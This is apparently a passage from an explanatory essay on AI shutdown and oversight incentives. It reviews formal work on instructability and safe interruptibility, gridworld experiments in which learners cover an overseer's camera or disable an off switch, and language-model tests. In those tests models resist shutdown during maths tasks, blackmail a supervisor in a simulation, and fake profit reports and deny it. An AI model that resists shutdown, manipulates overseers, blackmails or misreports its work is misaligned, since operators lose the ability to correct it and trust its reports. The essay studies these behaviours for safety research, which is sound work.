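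*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what we want for it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The proposed method removes the agent's incentive to control anything delicate. The agent may still affect delicate things by accident, so removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if those things are stable enough to withstand influence that isn't aimed at them. An operator's attention may not be that stable, since a month of uneventful summaries could make someone stop reading them.

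Penalising the side effect would require a way to measure it. Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) compares manipulation with a robot that might break a vase. Engineers can build a sensor that detects a broken vase and subtracts points, but nobody can build one that reliably detects unwanted manipulation. Taking the choice away from the agent is more practical. If a separate program writes the full log without using any of the factory's resources, the agent gains nothing by shortening it, though it can still affect the operators through everything else they see.

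### What counts as an intervention?

Every design that ignores or excludes interventions needs a definition of what counts as an intervention. Resets, edits and shutdowns are clear cases, but people do many other things that affect a run. The table shows what happens if the agent plans as though interventions never occur.

| What people might do | If it counts as an intervention | If it doesn't count |
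|---|---|---|
| Replace a failing disk | The agent plans as though the disk must last, and may slow production to spare it | It gains by hastening or delaying the repair |
| Cut the power | It makes no preparations for a power cut | It gains by influencing whoever controls the power |
| Fix a bug | It relies on the bug as though nobody will ever fix it | It gains by hiding a bug that helps it |
| Send new materials or instructions | It plans as though none will arrive | It gains by influencing what people send |
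| Extend the run | It wears out the machines by the original end date | It gains by persuading people to extend |

The agent plans badly for any operator action that counts as an intervention, and it still has the original reason to influence people over any action that doesn't. Suppose the agent would make 80 widgets without an extension and 8 more with one, and giving up 2 widgets to impress the operators would raise the chance of an extension from 20% to 70%. If extensions don't count as interventions, impressing the operators raises the agent's expected score from $80 + 0.2 \times 8 = 81.6$ to $78 + 0.7 \times 8 = 83.6$, so it tries to impress them.

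Designers also have to specify what happens when nobody intervenes. The power stays on only because people keep paying the bill, so if "no intervention" meant that people did nothing at all, the factory would lose power.

The incentive can return if the designers overlook another way the operators can interrupt the agent. Suppose they fix the operators' reset decision at "none" but forget that the operators can also cut the power. In the agent's planning world, the operators still dislike what they read 40% of the time but never order a reset. The agent might reasonably predict that they will cut the power instead. If that also leaves 30 widgets, plain reports are worth 60 and flattering ones 70, the same as before the fix. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes the same kind of omission, in which the design covers the button but not the bombs.

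The designers could penalise any attempt to influence the people who control the power, but the agent would then look for a way around the penalty, as it would with a penalty for deception. Soares and colleagues write that if a toaster design burns the bread, the designers shouldn't add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. It is better to add power cuts to the list of decisions fixed at "none", because the agent then gains nothing by preventing them, though this still depends on the list being complete.

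A more promising definition comes from Armstrong's virtual worlds, which follow fixed rules. An intervention could be any change to the sandbox that its own rules don't produce. That covers resets, power cuts and bug fixes without having to list them, and extensions too if the end date is one of the rules. It doesn't cover new materials and instructions, because the rules allow people to send them. The designers could fix those inputs in advance, but then nobody could respond to what happens during the run.

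### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the other direction, by asking what has to be true for people to be in control. In *Human Control*, an agent acts, a person decides whether to order a shutdown, and the agent acts again. The person has a utility function $H$ of their own, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

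1. **Obedience.** If the person orders a shutdown, the agent and all its helpers shut down: $P(\text{shutdown} \mid do(\text{order})) = 1$. The $do$ means that this must hold even in situations where the person wouldn't actually have given the order.
2. **Vigilance.** The agent's behaviour leaves the person vigilant. A vigilant person orders a shutdown whenever, given what they know, continuing has a lower expected $H$ than stopping. They may also order unnecessary shutdowns.
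3. **Caution.** Shutting down would leave the person no worse off than neutral on average: $E[H_{\text{shutdown}}] \geq 0$.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent never leaves the person with negative expected utility. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant person orders the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. The person therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

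Suppose letting a factory run continue is worth 10 to the operators 60% of the time and −20 the rest, while a shutdown is worth 0. With full logs, they can recognise the bad runs and stop them, for an average of 6. With one-line summaries, they can't tell the runs apart, and continuing is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$ on average. Vigilant operators would stop every run and get 0. Operators reassured by the summaries would let every run continue and lose 2 on average, even though the agent would have obeyed an order to stop.

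An agent can also avoid shutdown by becoming indispensable. Suppose the factory agent saves capacity by merging its software with the building's cooling system. The operators would now lose 30 by shutting it down. In a bad run they lose only 20 by letting it continue, so even vigilant operators leave it running.

Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meets the first two conditions if and only if it is "non-obstructive". An agent is non-obstructive if the person does at least as well as they would with a shutdown, even if their values and behaviour change, as long as the changes don't make them less vigilant. An agent that merely stops at the right times can fail this test. In their example, a chatbot manipulates a user's answer about whether to stop, then does the opposite of what the user says. If it knows exactly how the manipulation distorts the answer, it makes the right choice every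 time. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, their utility is −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown.

Some definitions of not resisting shutdown are weaker. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), for example, counts an agent as not resisting if it eventually shuts down, even if it first resists for a while or improperly influences the decision.

Removing a control incentive does not guarantee any of the three conditions. The agent might still build an unstoppable helper because that takes less effort, which breaks obedience. It might also delete the monitor, which undermines vigilance, or merge with the cooling system, which breaks caution. It would do these things to gain spare capacity or save effort, even if it could not influence the operators' decision.

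Carey and Everitt's guarantee for causal indifference, like their guarantee for compensation, has to assume vigilance and caution. It assumes less about obedience, only that some available policy would obey.

Carey and Everitt also propose making the three conditions explicit constraints, so that the agent maximises its ordinary reward only among policies that satisfy them. If any such policy exists, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. But vigilance and caution depend on the person's true utility function, and designers who could write that down could mostly just have the agent maximise it. Carey and Everitt therefore suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, or penalties for large or irreversible effects. They expect some existing methods to fall short, because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one. Even full instructability allows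 an agent to manipulate people as long as they gain overall. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* offers a more hopeful argument. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an urgent order to shut down is evidence that continuing would be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people will take it seriously. This doesn't always work. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent that tries to serve a person's unknown preferences manipulates them and then tries to decode their distorted answers. If it is wrong about the distortion, the person's average utility is −2/3, compared with 2/3 if it had left them alone and followed their instructions.

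A sandboxed goal also removes what the argument relies on. If the operators tell the factory agent that continuing will hurt someone outside the sandbox, it may well believe them, but their warning doesn't change the expected number of widgets.

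## Have agents with confined tasks acted on their overseers?

Simple learning programs have learned to cover an overseer's camera, disable an off switch, and behave well only where an overseer would see. Language models have interfered with shutdowns too, though mostly in tests that gave them conflicting instructions.

### A camera and six blocks

In September 2015, Stuart Armstrong sketched a toy world in which an agent with a very small task has a reason to defeat the mechanism that oversees it. The world is a 5-by-7 grid with six movable blocks and a hole. Pushing a block into the hole gives the agent a chance of a reward, but its designers want it to push in only one. A camera watches the bottom row and ends the run as soon as a block goes in. The agent can avoid being stopped by first pushing a block in front of the camera.

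Suppose each block has a 50% chance of earning the reward. With the camera working, the agent gets one try and succeeds half the time. If it uses one block to cover the camera, it can push in the other five and will earn at least one reward 97% of the time.

*AI Risk Demos*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes a working version. The agent, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns by trial and error which moves have led to reward in each position. It doesn't plan, and it has no model of what the camera does. It learned to cover the camera after perhaps 100,000 trials.

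People would have plenty of time to notice such a slow learner, so the page also predicts what an agent that plans ahead would do. In one variant, a human overseer stands in the grid and the agent can crush them. If the planner's model leaves out the overseer's power to end the run, its best plan is to push in one block as quickly as possible. If the model includes that power, its best plan is to crush the overseer and then push in every block. More search could have a similar effect. A planner might usually settle on a harmless plan after 1,000 search steps but usually find the harmful one after 10,000. These are only predictions, since the run the page reports used the DQN.

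Armstrong designed his world so that four of the five premises of the argument that an agent gains by influencing its operators hold. Ending the run lowers the score, the score is for the run that actually happens, the agent's moves affect what the camera sees, and the agent is able to cover the camera. The fifth premise is that the agent has a model of all this. The DQN learned to cover the camera without one, so trial and error can substitute for a model. But Armstrong deliberately included the loophole, so the demonstration can't show how often real systems would have one. A camera that follows a fixed rule is also easier to fool than an operator, who might wonder why the picture went dark.

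### Why some learners ignore interruptions

Some learning methods never pick up such tricks. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), imagine a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors. Because of these interruptions, a trip outside earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that treats them as part of the job will therefore stay inside, although its owners would rather it carried in boxes from outside.

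As the previous section explained, Q-learning ignores interruptions like these, while Sarsa can learn to avoid them. The difference lies in how they update $Q(s, a)$, their estimate of the reward that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

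Here $r$ is the reward the agent has just received, $s'$ is its new situation, $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action that actually comes next, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as an action that people force on the robot. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values a trip outside at 1 (ignoring discounting) however often people stop the robot because of rain. Sarsa includes the stops, which happen half the time, and gives the trip a value of 0.5. As a result, the Q-learning robot goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays inside.

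Roughly, a learner is "safely interruptible" if, despite interruptions during training, it still comes to behave as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa has it after a simple change. Such a learner is much like an agent that plans as though nobody could intervene, except that the assumption comes from the learning rule, so designers don't have to edit a model.

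The proof requires the off switch to be slightly unreliable during training, because an agent that people always interrupt in a certain situation never finds out what it could have done there. The probability that the agent responds to the switch must therefore start below 1 and rise towards 1. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, this probability is $1 - 1/\log t$ at step $t$, so the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps.

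In the gridworld of *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a learner that people interrupted during training went out of its way to disable the button they used, because this led to more reward in the long run. The paper then modifies the setup so that pressing the button takes control of the real machine while the agent's experience continues in a simulation as if nothing had happened. A press therefore no longer changes the agent's score, at least until the agent can tell the simulation from reality. The learner behaved very differently in this version, presumably for this reason.

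### The off-switch test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned the problem into a standard test. An agent must cross a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for every step. The direct route includes a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the tile by pressing a button elsewhere, but this detour lengthens the route from 8 steps to 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026).

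| Route | Score if nobody interrupts | Score if interrupted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 42 | −100 | −29 |
| Past the button | 38 | (can't happen) | 38 |

An agent that maximises its average score should disable the tile. Leike and colleagues measure safety by counting only the episodes without an interruption, and on that measure the direct route is better by 4 points. This amounts to conditioning on non-intervention, and they warn that using this measure as the agent's goal could introduce a bias.

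Two agents, A2C and Rainbow, each trained for a million steps. A2C learned to use the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after a small code change made its learning rule record the move that actually happened when the tile overrode the one Rainbow chose. Without this change, Rainbow could have learned that trying to walk on from that tile often fails, and so that the tile was worth disabling.

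*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether a learning method is "on-policy" or "off-policy" doesn't predict whether the agent ignores interruptions. Leike and colleagues had used this distinction to explain the difference between the agents. On-policy methods such as Sarsa and A2C learn about the behaviour they are currently following, while off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn about the best behaviour while following another. Sarsa can be applied in two ways when people can override the agent. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens, while "Virtual" Sarsa uses the one the agent would have chosen. Both are on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does.

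Langlois and Everitt also built a test with an overseer. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more point in either place. When the agent enters reality, the overseer first checks what the agent would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points. In 10% of cases, the environment sends the agent to the place it didn't choose.

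They compared Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa with evolution strategies, which vary an agent's behaviour at random and keep whatever earns the most reward. They also ran all four on the off-switch grid and on a grid with a bottle of whisky, where drinking earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random.

| Method | With the overseer | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
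|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Exploits the flaw everywhere, so the overseer aborts its task | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Works honestly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

The results with the overseer were the same in all 100 training runs. Training with evolution strategies produced something close to the factory agent's flattering reports. The agent ends up in the simulation 10% of the time, and working honestly there loses it 1 point, or 0.1 on average. In the other 90% of cases, the agent earns 3 points instead of losing 3, an average gain of 5.4. The agent gives up a little reward to control what its overseer sees, and it learned to do this without any model of the overseer.

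Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, even though they get less reward, because they exploit the flaw where the overseer can see it. But these learners act on the assumption that they will always carry out the move they choose, so they ignore not only interruptions but also the random moves that follow a drink in the whisky grid. An agent like this might not learn to avoid damaging itself.

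Language models may not share the safer behaviour, because developers commonly train them with policy-gradient methods, which Leike and colleagues list as not safely interruptible without modification.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the 2017 grids to four language models, for 100 episodes each. On the off-switch grid, one version of the Qwen3 model scored close to the maximum for safety, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, froze, and concluded that it must have picked the object up. The prompts didn't explain the grid's rules, so none of the models could have known at the start what the button did.

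The models also took a forbidden shortcut in another grid, whether or not a supervisor was present. That is unsafe, but it is no sign that they took the supervisor into account. These results provide very little evidence about whether the models had an incentive to influence anyone.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown test on language models. It first reported results in 2025, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that the study included over 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later questions anyway.

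According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which describes the 2026 version of the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models in the user's message to allow a shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the message added that this applied even if it interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. *The Law of Stop* reports resistance rates as high as 97% for models explicitly told to allow shutdown.

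In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that unclear instructions explain this behaviour better than a drive to survive. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a similar task, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down. Stopping to save its work counted as non-compliance.

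| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown message appeared | 84% |
| That complying took priority over the maths, and how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

The instructions had to explain how to comply because the model sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, over 500 runs. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might return in a different environment or a larger sample. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

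Gemini may also have doubted that the shutdown was real. In a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and failed to comply, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Few failures remained when it had been told to comply, but it considered this possibility in 89% of them.

A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot in December 2025 repeated the comparison on a small scale. With Palisade's instructions, which included a request to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with the 23% Palisade had found. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it never resisted in another 100 runs. The replication used only one model, and 100 runs without resistance are still consistent with a true rate of up to 3%.

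### Unclear instructions or an instrumental incentive?

A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model's compliance with clear instructions doesn't show that it lacks an instrumental reason to avoid shutdown. The model may see that staying on would help with the task but give more weight to an explicit order. In that case, an instruction about shutdown prevents resistance to shutdown but not the other harmful actions that might help with a task.

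In its reply, the team distinguished a narrow incentive to avoid shutdown from a general one. A model has the narrow incentive when shutdown would prevent it from finishing a particular task. A general tendency to preserve itself would come from training and wouldn't depend on the task. The team argued that the narrow incentive, together with ordinary instruction-following, explains all the results. The commenter answered that this reasoning was what had worried people in the first place, since a capable model can apply it to almost any task.

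The commenter is right that the narrow incentive is enough for a sandboxed goal, since the factory agent cares about a shutdown only because it would lose widgets. Gemini complied fully after it had submitted its answers, which is consistent with this, because a shutdown could no longer affect the task.

But it fits Google DeepMind's explanation equally well, since a model that isn't sure which of two instructions takes priority will also stop resisting once they no longer conflict. Clarifying the instructions doesn't show which explanation is right, because it changes what the model is trying to do, whereas the goal in the factory stays fixed at widgets whatever the operators say. The maths test therefore shows that models will sometimes resist shutdown to complete a task, but not whether they do so because they are maximising a confined score.

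*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that this is a single task in which nobody comes to harm, and that most of the resistance that remains after a plain instruction comes from Grok 4. These are good reasons not to generalise from the percentages. The models in this exchange also all date from 2025, so newer ones may have quite different rates.

### Acting on the people who decide

Palisade's models interfered with the shutdown mechanism, much as the factory agent disconnects its reset button, but they had no way to influence whether anybody ordered the shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests seven models on three sets of software tasks, does not test for that influence either. It checks whether a model complies once a shutdown request arrives, so a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one would count as fully compliant, as the paper notes. It also covers only goals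 given in the prompt, not goals the model might have acquired in training.

In another test, models directly tried to change an operator's decision. Anthropic placed them in a simulated company, where fictional emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut them down and was having an affair. According to *The Law of Stop*, leading models blackmailed the supervisor in 79% to 96% of runs. But the emails supplied the material for blackmail, and the models weren't working on a task confined to a sandbox.

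*The Law of Stop* also describes a case study closer to the factory, in which AI agents doing financial work faced dismissal if they performed badly. The agents faked profit reports, overwrote the underlying data, and denied it when confronted. The faked reports are an almost literal example of flattering reports. But the threat of dismissal was explicit, so the agents may have been responding to the threat itself and not to its effect on their task.

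*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an August 2026 investigation for METR, which evaluates AI models. The investigation found that agents that had left a test environment most often did so to learn how its scorer worked. This supports the idea that a task's score can give an agent reasons to act outside the task, but the finding concerns a scorer, not an operator deciding whether to intervene.

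*ShutdownMod* suggests that future tests should let agents influence whether and when a shutdown request is sent. For a sandboxed goal, researchers could also give a model the same simulated factory each time, but separately vary whether a reset reduces the final count and whether the operators read the model's reports before deciding whether to reset. If the model plays down the jams only when a reset would reduce the count and the operators read its reports, it is probably trying to prevent resets. If it plays them down in every version, it may just have a habit of sounding positive.
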